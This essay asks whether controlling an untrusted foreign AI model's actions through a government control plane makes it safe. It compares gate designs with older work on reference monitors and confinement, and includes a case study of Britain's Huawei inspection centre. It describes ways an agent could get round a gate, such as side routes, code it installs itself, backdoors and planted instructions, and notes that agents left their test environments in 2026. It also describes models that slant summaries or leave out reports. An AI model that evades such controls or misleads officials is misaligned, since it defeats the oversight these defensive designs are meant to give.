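# Does controlling what an untrusted foreign AI model can do make it safe for governments to use?

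## Foreign models, control planes and what "safe" means

A foreign AI model is one whose developer is subject to another state's law, wherever the model runs. Governments use such models to summarise documents, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks from start to finish. Many of these governments have reason to distrust the supplier, because it answers to a rival state or because an ally could withdraw the product at short notice. A model is called untrusted when its user relies on neither the developer's good faith nor the model's good behaviour. Some writers argue that a government can use an untrusted model safely if the government's own systems control which of the model's proposals take effect.

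### How text becomes an action

A large language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Further training makes its predictions useful as answers. When a person or program supplies some text, the finished model calculates a continuation one fragment at a time. Nobody writes the model's behaviour as rules, so an inspector cannot read the weights the way a programmer reads code.

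The model's output is text, which changes nothing by itself. Ordinary software around the model turns it into an agent, which *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet* (Park and Siddique, 2026) describes as a networked program that finds services, uses tools, delegates authority and makes transactions on someone's behalf. The model acts through tool calls, which are written requests that the software carries out. Suppose a ministry uses an agent to pay invoices. The software first gives the model a list of the tools it may request, perhaps one that looks up a supplier and one that makes a payment, with the format for each request. It then gives the model an invoice. The model writes a short structured passage that names the payment tool, an account and an amount. The software sends the payment order to the bank, using a key that it holds and the model never needs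 to see. It passes the bank's reply back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. In the same way, a model's output can become a changed file or a signal to industrial machinery, as *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) points out.

The execution boundary is the line between what a model proposes and what takes effect in the world. In the ministry's case, it lies between the structured passage and the payment order. The gate is the checkpoint on that line. Its software rules might allow small payments to known suppliers, refuse any payment to a new account, and refer everything else to an official, called the approver, who must consent before the payment is made. The control plane is the wider set of systems that runs the gate, holds the keys, decides which model gets each task, applies the rules and keeps the logs.

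Not every agent comes with such a separation. According to the abstract of a talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), a conference for people who build agents, every major framework mixes the software that carries out tasks with the layer that should govern authority. The speaker proposes a layer outside the agent that checks permissions at fixed boundaries, whatever happens inside the agent. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) offers the nearest equivalent for governments. It defines "decision sovereignty" as a state's authoritative control over an AI-supported decision, including which outputs may inform which operations, when one version of a model replaces another, what the system refuses to do and what the logs record. The paper argues that a state can use foreign models extensively and stay in command, so long as a layer of its own governs routing, constraints, logging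 and final approval. It also argues that a human signature is not enough, because if the supplier in effect determines the options that reach the official, the official remains responsible but has lost much of the control.

### Why governments face the choice now

In late 2026, the strongest models are American, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and most countries make neither. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American companies mostly sell their best systems as hosted models instead, which the developer or a cloud company runs and the customer reaches over a network.

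The concentration follows from the cost of computing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at around 75 per cent and China's at 15, with roughly 10 per cent everywhere else. Only 32 countries host data centres built for AI. The institute concluded that full self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries, and that going without the best systems is one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. Few states could train a leading model of their own even if they wanted to, but the second conclusion is more debatable than the first, since a state can reasonably decide to do some work without AI.

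Chinese developers offer an alternative to American suppliers. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven with formidable systems: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5, released with open weights in February 2026, scored just behind two leading American models of the time on popular coding benchmarks. Network access to such models costs a fraction of what it does for their American equivalents.

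A government outside the United States and China therefore chooses between a better American model that it can only rent and a somewhat weaker Chinese model that it can keep, but from a state it may trust less. The European Union has so far relied on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The United States has the best models at home, so it mostly has to decide whether any agency or contractor should use Chinese ones.

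### Three ways to run a foreign model

How much a government exposes itself depends heavily on where the model runs and who looks after it.

| | Who sees the data | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted abroad | The developer or its cloud company, and any authority that can compel them | The developer, at any time | The developer, or its government by order |
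| Domestic cloud, managed by the supplier | The government, and the supplier's staff as far as contract and encryption allow | The supplier, through updates that the customer may be able to delay | The supplier, or its government by order |
| Open weights on the government's own sealed computers | The government | The government | The government |

When a model is hosted abroad, the supplier receives every question and any documents the user attaches. *Challenging US dominance* (Bômont and Rühlig, 2025), written for the EU's security studies institute, reported that DeepSeek's terms of service allow the company to store user data in China and train on it. South Korea's data protection authority found that the personal information of more than a million South Koreans had gone to China without their consent. American suppliers keep data too. In its *Statement on the US government directive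 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable model so that it can study attempts to defeat the model's safeguards.

The supplier of a hosted model can also replace it without any action by the customer. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), pointed out that some business systems automatically adopt the latest model. A ministry with such a system may test one model in March and depend on another in April.

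Moving the service into a domestic data centre gives a government less control than it might seem to. The data may stay in the country, and domestic courts have jurisdiction over the building, but the supplier still installs the updates and usually owns the weights. Contracts also differ on who holds the encryption keys and whether foreign staff can log in, so the protection that domestic hosting offers varies widely. The Tony Blair Institute is sceptical of "sovereignty as a service", its term for packages of local clouds and compliance layers that, in its view, simulate autonomy while deepening dependence.

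The third arrangement breaks most of these ties. The government downloads the weights and runs them on machines with no outside connection. The developer receives no data and has no channel for altering or stopping the model. Whatever the developer did to the model before release remains in the weights, though, and the government may know little about it. Bômont and Rühlig note that DeepSeek's R1 was open-weight but not fully open-source, because the company did not release all its training data or code. A user can therefore run and modify such a model but cannot reconstruct how it came to behave as it does.

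Sealed operation also requires the government to pay for the hardware and staff to run the model. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone fill 744 gigabytes of memory. Holding them takes several specialised chips working together, and serving users takes additional memory. The government must also fetch and test each new version itself or fall behind.

### What developers owe their states

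A developer's good intentions offer little protection if its government can overrule them. The two countries whose companies lead the field both have such powers, which pose different risks to foreign customers in each case.

The central Chinese text is the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted that June and amended in 2018. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require that help. Article 16 allows their officers to enter restricted premises and consult or take files if they have the required documents, and Article 10 extends intelligence work beyond China's borders. Obstruction can bring disciplinary action, up to fifteen days' detention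 or prosecution. The law does not mention AI or specify whether "assistance" could include altering a product.

Readings of these articles differ. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), in its 2023 bulletin *Safeguarding Our Future*, interprets them as imposing an affirmative duty to give the intelligence agencies access or to collaborate with them. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, thought it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to require active information gathering. The law penalizes only obstruction, and it requires the agencies to act lawfully. Yet Daum also accepted that a company would find a direct request from the security services hard to resist. Remler goes further, arguing that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the party. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the statute means, and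 less about whether a foreign government should count on a Chinese company to refuse.

Other Chinese rules affect models more directly. According to Remler, measures from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. An open-weight model's parameters are public, but its training data usually are not, so Chinese officials can learn things about the model that a foreign buyer cannot. A 2021 rule requires companies to report security flaws in their software to the authorities, and forbids them to share the flaws abroad until the authorities have assessed them. The NCSC sees that delay as a chance for the state to exploit the flaws first.

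These duties affect a hosted service every day it runs, but they can affect a downloaded model only before the download. This is one reason the sealed arrangement appeals to governments that distrust Beijing.

The American powers at issue mainly allow the government to withhold technology. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company exports sensitive technology. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without a public rulemaking, by sending a single company an "is informed" letter. It has done so fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

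In June 2026 the department applied this instrument to particular AI models for the first known time, in a letter that led Anthropic to switch off two of its Claude models for all customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two authorities that the letter invoked: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still before Congress. An American customer with staff in Canada has sued,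 arguing that the letter exceeded the department's powers. Such lawsuits may eventually narrow the power, but they would not keep a foreign ministry's service running in the meantime.

The letter covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, so it may apply to a model that an American company manages in another country's data centre. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar legal process can also compel American providers to hand over data that they store abroad.

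### Four meanings of "safe"

People who disagree about whether a foreign model is safe often have different dangers in mind. A Chinese model running on computers with no outside connection can't send secrets out, and its supplier can't suddenly withdraw it, but it may still slant every briefing it drafts. It helps to distinguish four meanings of "safe".

The first is that the model causes no unauthorised act, meaning that no payment, deletion or command takes effect without the government's permission. A gate exists to prevent such acts, but an authorised act can still be harmful. If the model proposes a payment to a fraudster and an official approves it, the government loses the money even though the gate worked as designed.

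Safety can also mean that no secrets leak. With a hosted model, any secret in a question is sent out before the model proposes anything, so a gate that examines proposals cannot stop the leak. The control plane can help earlier by removing names or refusing to send certain files, but this gives the model less to work with. On sealed computers, the remaining danger is what people carry out of them, such as a program that the model wrote and that later runs on a connected machine.

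A third meaning of "safe" concerns the judgement of the people who use the model. A model can mislead a minister without making any tool call, by dropping an inconvenient paragraph from a summary or softening a threat in a translation. The order that follows is fully authorised and comes from a person. This worry extends beyond Chinese models. Bômont and Rühlig observe that any model reflects its training data and the political values in that data, and Remler records that Chinese military commentators feared in 2023 that Western systems could subtly influence users' behaviour.

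Lastly, by "safe" a government may mean that the model will stay available and keep behaving like the one it tested. This matters more as use grows, because an office that has handed a task to an agent may no longer have the staff to do it by hand. A gate that can stop a model from acting cannot keep the service running if the model becomes unavailable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), other countries reportedly renewed their efforts to rely less on American technology after the June order.

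## The argument for relying on the gate, premise by premise

The argument for relying on the gate comes mostly from abstract designs, so a concrete example helps. Suppose a defence ministry downloads the weights of a foreign model and runs it on a sealed network. Logistics staff use it to track fuel and plan convoys, and intelligence staff use it to translate and summarise reports. The ministry's own control plane sits between the model and every other system on the network, and an officer must approve any large movement of supplies.

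### The proponents' designs

The fullest proposal for military use is *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, which Peng Wei and Wesley Shu published in March 2026. They divide decision sovereignty into control over six things: policy, task routing, model versions, constraints, audit and final action.

To keep all six in the state's hands, Wei and Shu propose a system with six layers. In the ministry, a report that a bridge has collapsed would arrive through an input layer, which labels it with its source and reliability. The foreign model, in the analytical layer, drafts a new convoy route. An orchestration layer puts the draft into a standard format and decides whether to try another model or refer the case upwards. A constraint layer applies the ministry's rules, and an authorisation layer holds the order until an officer approves it. An audit layer records the model version,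 the prompt, the rules that applied and what people did. The foreign model occupies only the analytical layer and cannot trigger a serious action by itself. Because every model's output arrives in the same format, the ministry can replace the model without rebuilding its command software.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted the paper, which lists the threats posed by a supplier with too much leverage. A supplier can build restrictions into a model, change it through updates, threaten to withdraw it, or leave the customer unable to reconstruct why the model refused a request. Staff may also adapt their expectations to whatever the product does well. Wei and Shu stress that none of this requires bad intent. Their design protects much less against a model that someone has deliberately altered to deceive its users.

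Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and report no tests. They withhold the inner workings of their system, the Energetic Paradigm, as trade secrets, so readers can judge its layout but not whether a working version exists or performs well. Wei is affiliated with a college of plant protection at Southwest University in China, and Shu with an institute that bears the system's name.

*When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026) describes a more detailed mechanism. It separates a compute plane, which does the calculating and may be in any country, from an authority plane, which decides what may take effect and stays under the control of whoever sets the policy. In one example, a foreign model concludes that flood-relief applicant 472 qualifies for a payment of 25,000 in local currency. Software turns that conclusion into a record of the recipient, amount,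 purpose and payment system, but no money moves yet. The authority plane checks the record against the relief programme's rules. If the record passes, the authority plane issues a permission that works once, expires quickly and fits only that record. The treasury's payment gateway then compares the permission with the payment it has been asked to make. If somebody has changed the amount to 250,000, the two don't match and no payment goes out.

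The two designs give people different roles. Wei and Shu place human reviewers at fixed checkpoints. Das expects agents to propose actions faster than people can review them, and would convert policy in advance into rules that a machine applies immediately. These rules can require human approval. The difference matters in practice for a ministry, because an officer who must read every order will soon become the slowest part of the system.

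Das's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit one, and submission does not mean the task force endorses it. Das, an independent inventor, wrote the draft alone. It expires in March 2027.

The strongest claim is that European regulators can have an absolute veto over every fragment of text that a model abroad generates. *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* (2026) promises this, using the same vocabulary of compute and authority planes, but it is a post on a European Commission discussion platform and does not represent Commission policy. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), by Wang, who works for a Toronto company, makes a narrower claim about organisations that deploy AI. Wang argues that final authority over an action should belong to the organisation that authorises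 it and bears the consequences, because the developer does not know a customer's legal duties or chain of approval. But Wang also accepts that developers often learn of a model's dangerous capabilities first, and would leave them a strong say over its release. That concession exposes a weakness for the ministry, which knows its depots and its enemies but not the model as the developer does, and a developer under a hostile state may not share what it knows.

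### Older work on untrusted programs

Governments faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel that advised the US Air Force on sharing computers among people with different security clearances. The panel worried most that a malicious user with permission to write programs might use one to take control of the operating system and read other people's secrets. It recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

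A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson used a Honeywell computer of the time to show how easily a real system falls short. Its hardware kept each ordinary program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check when the operating system did work on the program's behalf. The whole operating system was too large to serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson made a similar criticism of every other commercial system then available.

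*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected lessons like these into design principles. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when engineers may be tempted to make exceptions. Least privilege gives each program only the powers its job requires, so the ministry's translation service would have no access to fuel orders. Under two further principles, the gate should refuse anything that no rule expressly permits and, where possible, require two separate keys, so that one deceived official cannot release the fuel alone.

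These principles mostly concern what a program may reach. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes another difficulty, which arises when a program legitimately receives secrets. In its example, a customer runs somebody else's service program on confidential data. Even if the customer blocks all unauthorised access, the program can leak the data to the program's owner or do its job badly. It could leak information by encoding it in the bill, or by slowing the computer down and speeding it up in a pattern that another program can detect. Complete isolation would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical, and doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system.

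Lampson saw no general technical remedy for a program that does its work badly, short of certifying the program. The customer at least keeps the incorrect outputs as evidence for a claim against the supplier. Such evidence is weaker when the program is a language model. Anyone can show that a payroll total is wrong by adding up the figures again, but a summary that plays down a threat may look like a defensible judgement even after the threat has become real.

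### Four premises

Control over actions does not by itself make a model safe. To get from the gate to that conclusion, a proponent needs four premises:

1. Mediation: every effect the model can have on the world passes through the gate.
2. Recognition: the gate can tell harmful proposals from harmless ones.
3. Inertness: output that is not an action does no serious harm.
4. Continuity: the state can keep the model running and unchanged without the supplier.

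Mediation and recognition together imply that no harmful action takes effect. "Effect" has to include the release of information, or a model could leak secrets without breaking any rule. Inertness covers everything else the model produces, and continuity covers the damage a state suffers if its model disappears or changes.

The ministry could be harmed if any one of these premises fails. A fuel order might reach a depot without passing through the gate. An officer might approve a convoy along a road that the enemy is watching, because nothing in the order looks wrong. If the inertness premise fails, a misleading intelligence summary can lead a general to issue a bad order. And a ministry that depends on the model to plan convoys may lose access to it, or find that it has become obsolete, in the middle of a war.

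How firmly each premise must hold depends on what the model is used for. A ministry that uses it only to schedule paper deliveries can tolerate weak recognition, since the worst mistake would do little harm. If the ministry uses it only to summarise intelligence, mediation hardly matters and safety depends almost entirely on inertness.

None of the proponents defends all four premises. Das claims mediation only for effects that the deployer chooses to protect, and acknowledges that the design does not make the model's analysis correct, hide unencrypted data from a foreign computer, guarantee continued access to a foreign service or override foreign law. The draft therefore does not show that the system is safe. It supports the much narrower conclusion that a system does not gain the power to complete an action just by calculating or recommending it.

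Wei and Shu would secure continuity by replacing the model instead of keeping it. They sensibly suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Replacement can substitute for keeping the same model if another supplier offers a comparable one and staff have practised the change. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, supports the Tony Blair Institute's doubts about buying sovereignty as a package, because it finds that the offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI often change how buyers depend on those companies without ending that dependence. On inertness, Wei and Shu's warning that a human signature is not enough counts against the argument.

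*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* describes a veto over every fragment of text, so that summaries and advice would pass through the gate along with actions. This shifts the burden from inertness to recognition, because the gate would need some way to distinguish a misleading sentence from an honest one. A digital key can establish who authorised a sentence but not whether it is true. The post proposes comparing a "fingerprint" of the model's internal logic with an approved pattern, but it reports no experiment showing that such a fingerprint can separate sound reasoning from deceptive reasoning.

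### Does every effect pass through the gate?

The main advantage of mediation is that nobody has to understand the model. In the ministry, the model holds no passwords, and only the gate can send orders to the depots. If the model requests a delivery to an unlisted destination, the gate blocks it. This happens whether the request was caused by a training error, an instruction hidden in a document the model has read, or a backdoor (behaviour that someone planted to appear only when a particular input is present).

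Some rules also reduce harm without anyone having to judge the proposal. If no order can move more than a tenth of the fuel reserve in a day, a bad order that everyone mistakes for a good one can do only limited damage. The logs let investigators find out afterwards which request led to which movement. These gains are substantial, and they apply to a domestic model or a careless clerk as much as to a foreign model.

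Das wrote a program to test the mechanism with simulated medical records, emergency alerts and benefit payments. It passed all 741 of its automated tests, 260 of which concerned the separation of foreign computing from domestic authority. Some tests changed the recipient or the amount after approval. In others, up to 32 processes tried to use one permission at once, and only one succeeded. Authorising, checking and carrying out a simulated payment took about two milliseconds on average. That time excludes network delays and a real payment system, but it suggests the checks themselves need not slow a ministry down much.

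The tests are weaker evidence about whether a real gate covers every route. In the program, the compute plane's direct attempt to act always fails because Das wrote the program that way. A real computer has an operating system, network cards and administrators, any of which may provide a route around the gate, and Das explicitly makes no claim that the tests rule this out.

The draft lists many possible side routes, including direct network connections, database passwords, administrators' interfaces, debugging ports, shared memory, spare signing keys and the clipboard. The ministry's logistics database is probably older than the model. A maintenance contractor may have a separate login, and a reporting tool installed ten years ago may write to the same tables that the depots read. If the model's output can reach either one, it can move fuel without passing through the gate. Closing such routes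 means finding them first, often in systems whose original engineers have left.

Das grades installations by how hard they are to bypass. The weakest only keeps logs. A software gateway is stronger, but a privileged administrator or a compromised machine may be able to bypass it. Enforcement by the host computer is stronger than that, and special hardware at the point where data leaves the machine is stronger still. A ministry that adds a gate to its existing systems will probably begin with the software gateway, since that requires the fewest changes, so it should not assume it has the protection of the hardware version.

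Officers can also weaken the gate for convenience. One who is tired of approving fuel orders one at a time may approve the whole week's orders on Monday. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed. Here the facts may have changed too, since a delivery that was harmless on Monday may be disastrous on Thursday, after the front line has moved.

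The gate itself must also be trustworthy, which is difficult if the control plane does many things. A system that labels sources, chooses between models, translates formats, applies rules and keeps logs is unlikely to be small enough to test completely, as Anderson required. The ministry's best course is probably to keep the final check very small and treat the rest of the control plane as useful software that may fail. The check would still run on chips, firmware and an operating system made by others. Anderson warned that when a manufacturer maintains the underlying software, the customer cannot certify that it contains no "trap doors", or hidden ways past the controls. Few states make all of these components, so a gate against a foreign model may well depend on other foreign products.

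Confinement is difficult even on a sealed network. One of Lampson's conditions is that a confined program keep nothing from one use to the next. A finished model meets this condition, since ordinary use does not change its weights. The software around it often does not, because agents commonly save notes and past conversations for later tasks. If the ministry runs a single agent for both logistics and intelligence, a detail from a secret report could turn up in a convoy plan that every driver reads, even with no outside connection and no malice. Separate installations for the two departments would prevent this, but they would cost more and could not combine the departments' information, which may be what the ministry bought the agent to do.

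How far the gate can be relied on depends heavily on what the model is allowed to do. Anderson thought that the Air Force could build a reasonably secure system on existing machines if trustworthy people built it and users could only submit queries. He did not think the same of a system that let users write and run programs, because they could then look for weaknesses that the designers had missed. An agent that can only fill in five kinds of form is like the user who can only submit queries, while an agent that writes and runs its own programs is like Anderson's malicious user, whether or not it has anything like malice. Such an agent can also try far more ways past the gate in a night than a person could. The danger is real, since AI agents left their test environments in 2026, as Sherman recounted in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026).

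Testing can find side routes but can't prove that none remain. By 1972, the teams that the US government had assigned to break into computer systems had always succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, because the result depended heavily on the team's skill. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that to show a system prevents all unauthorised use, one has to show that its designers anticipated every possible threat. They added that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

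Mediation is therefore plausible for an agent with a short list of permitted requests, on a new network with few other connections. It becomes less plausible as the ministry lets the agent write programs, adds it to old systems or allows it more tools. A government can control all of these, so careful engineering can at least make a failure of mediation less likely.

### What reaches the gate

Even complete mediation of actions covers only part of what a model produces. In the ministry, its output takes five forms.

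| Output | Example | What the gate can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Action request | Send 40,000 litres of fuel to the northern depot | The whole request, before anything moves |
| Computer code | A program that calculates each unit's need for spare parts | The text of the program and the request to install it, but not everything it will do later |
| Recommendation | Advice to supply the northern depot before the southern one | Only the order that an officer gives afterwards |
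| Summary | One page on forty intelligence reports | Nothing, unless the ministry also checks text |
| Omission | A report of enemy movement that the summary leaves out | Nothing, since the output contains no trace of it |

The gate exists to check action requests. These have a fixed format, and software can compare each part with a rule or a record. The gate can confirm that the northern depot is real, that it has room for the fuel and that the officer has the authority to approve the delivery. But it may still be unable to check whether the north is the right place to send fuel.

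The model's code also reaches the gate, but its effects come later. Once installed, the spare-parts program may run every night for years with whatever access its users give it, and a fault may matter only when stocks run low. To keep mediation intact, the ministry must put the program's actions through a gate too. If it treats the program as domestic software because one of its officers approved the installation, it creates a route around the gate.

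The model's recommendation appears as text on a screen. The officer reads that the northern depot should come first, agrees, and enters the order personally. At the gate, this looks exactly like any other order from an authorised officer. Wei and Shu would count this as a success for human authority if the officer could reject the advice and see which model, data and rules produced it. Whether an officer with twenty decisions to make that hour would check those details or reject the advice depends on human behaviour, which the gate does not control.

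The ministry could extend the gate to summaries by requiring a second model or an analyst to compare each one with its sources. That would catch invented facts and some distortions. Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary of forty reports has to leave out most of what they contain. The checker would need to know that the enemy movement in report 31 mattered more than the weather in report 12, which is the judgement the ministry asked the foreign model to make. An analyst can make that judgement by reading all forty reports, but then the summary has saved no time.

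## Britain's attempt to contain Huawei by inspection and network limits

From 2010 to 2020, Britain let its telephone companies install equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that the government did not fully trust, while specialists inspected the products. In January 2020 it added limits on where in their networks the companies could use the equipment and how much of it they could use. No other attempt to contain an untrusted foreign supplier has lasted as long or left such a detailed public record. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a telephone mast carries calls without an official approving each one, and Britain controlled the equipment's position in the network rather than its individual actions.

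### The centre at Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but every permanent member of staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. Its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, decided which products mattered to national security. (From here on, "NCSC" means this British body, not the American counterintelligence body with the same initials.) The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*.

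That board had supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and its members also included officials and representatives of the telephone companies. If members disagreed, GCHQ had the final word. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and found no major concerns. Their audit did not cover the quality of the inspections or whether the arrangement was sensible, so although it was good evidence that the centre was independent, it did not show whether the centre was effective.

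The inspectors read Huawei's source code, tested its hardware and built copies of the operators' networks to see how the products behaved together. The NCSC wanted them to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average they did. They normally sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. Huawei had to know about a flaw to repair it, but this meant telling a Chinese company about flaws in British networks that had not yet been fixed. The board disclosed in its *Annual Report 2020* that in 2019 the centre held back the full details of a nationally significant flaw until the British side had assessed the danger and begun to deal with it.

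The centre could not block a purchase, and the board had no power over what operators bought. Each operator was responsible for managing the risk in its own network. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to move soon to a version that the centre could assess. It had not moved by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*.

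### What "limited assurance" meant

In its *1st Annual Report* (2015), *2016 Annual Report* and 2017 report, the board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it lowered this to "only limited assurance", and it repeated that verdict in the next two reports.

| Report | Products evaluated in the year covered | Source code matched to Huawei's released software | Conclusion |
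|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One product, not yet installed | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | One product, which no operator could install | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | 24 | Eight builds | No overall improvement in quality |

By "limited assurance", the board meant that the inspectors' work could not support a confident promise that Britain would be able to manage the risks over the long term. It did not mean that someone had attacked the networks or that they were more vulnerable than the year before. The NCSC advised that even limited assurance was possible only because the inspectors by then understood the defects in the installed equipment fairly well. It expected products that the centre had not yet examined to be harder to manage. In an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei how to fix a product, as it did once in 2019, but it did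 not consider this a sustainable way to run a network.

### Was the inspected code the running code?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into binary code, which a machine can run but people find very hard to read. Inspecting the source code is useful only if the binary code in the network came from it. Otherwise a manufacturer could show the inspectors harmless code and install different code.

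To check, inspectors can rebuild the product from the source code and compare the result with the version the manufacturer released. The board called a successful match "binary equivalence". The two versions did not have to be identical, but the inspectors had to be able to explain the differences.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all of it, and finished sending the new packages about a year later. Each contained more code than the package it replaced. Huawei may have had an innocent reason for sending only some of the code, but the inspectors had spent about seven years working from incomplete material. The board gave all three of its favourable verdicts during that period, and in hindsight they look too generous.

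Having the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei's process for building software was too disorderly to repeat. The machines on which its engineers built new versions contained remnants of earlier ones. Some compilers were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some could produce different results from the same source code. The centre could not easily recreate many of these build environments. Huawei and the centre therefore tried to repair the process for four pilot products. They succeeded with one, a broadband product, but no operator could install it, because it needed versions of other software that the British networks did not have.

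By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. The board welcomed this, but pointed out that each match was still a special project for Britain and not part of Huawei's routine work, so the NCSC doubted that the matches would continue. Huawei also supplied so many variants that the inspectors had to repeat their work. In 2019 the four British mobile operators were using five versions of its 5G base station. Huawei said all five belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on inspections in other countries.

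Checking that the product in use is the one that was tested would be much easier with an open-weight AI model than with Huawei's equipment. A government can calculate a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file and confirm in minutes that it is running the model it tested. It cannot do this with a hosted model. A matching fingerprint also does not show whether the developer planted a backdoor before release.

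### Bad engineering and hostile intent

The inspectors mostly found poor workmanship. In 2018 they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, including default passwords, weak encryption and errors that could let an outsider crash the equipment.

The 2019 report describes one mobile base station in detail. Its software relied on OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library that encrypts communications and therefore needs prompt updates. An early version of the base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four releases, and 304 partial copies, from fourteen. Huawei cut this to six full copies in a later version, but that version still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

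Huawei's own rules required programmers to avoid certain functions for copying data, because they can write past the end of the memory set aside for the data. In the code for a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11 per cent of the direct calls to one family of copying functions used unsafe versions, as did about 22 per cent of those to another family. In places, programmers had also redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one, and anyone searching the source code for the forbidden name would have missed these cases. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

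The NCSC believed the defects came from a lack of basic engineering competence rather than interference by the Chinese state, but it warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. In a statement from Huawei (2019), the company's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went much further and presented the report as confirmation that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors.

The report doesn't support that reading. The NCSC's opinion covered only the defects the inspectors had found, and at the time they could not confirm that the code they were reading was the code in the network. A hostile state also doesn't need to plant a backdoor in a product that is already full of exploitable mistakes. A memory error looks the same whether it is accidental or deliberate, so a large number of ordinary errors makes a deliberate one harder to recognise. China's 2021 rule on reporting security flaws adds to the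 risk, because the state may be the first to learn of accidental ones.

Repairs were slow and sometimes created new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that could switch off the product's remaining protections. Many circuit boards also ran an old operating system that kept all its programs in one shared area of memory, so a flaw in one program could expose the rest. Huawei and the operators updated or replaced 17 per cent of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 per cent in 2020. A further 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life that year. Huawei had promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the oversight board praised the company's progress on particular faults but found no overall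 improvement in quality during 2020.

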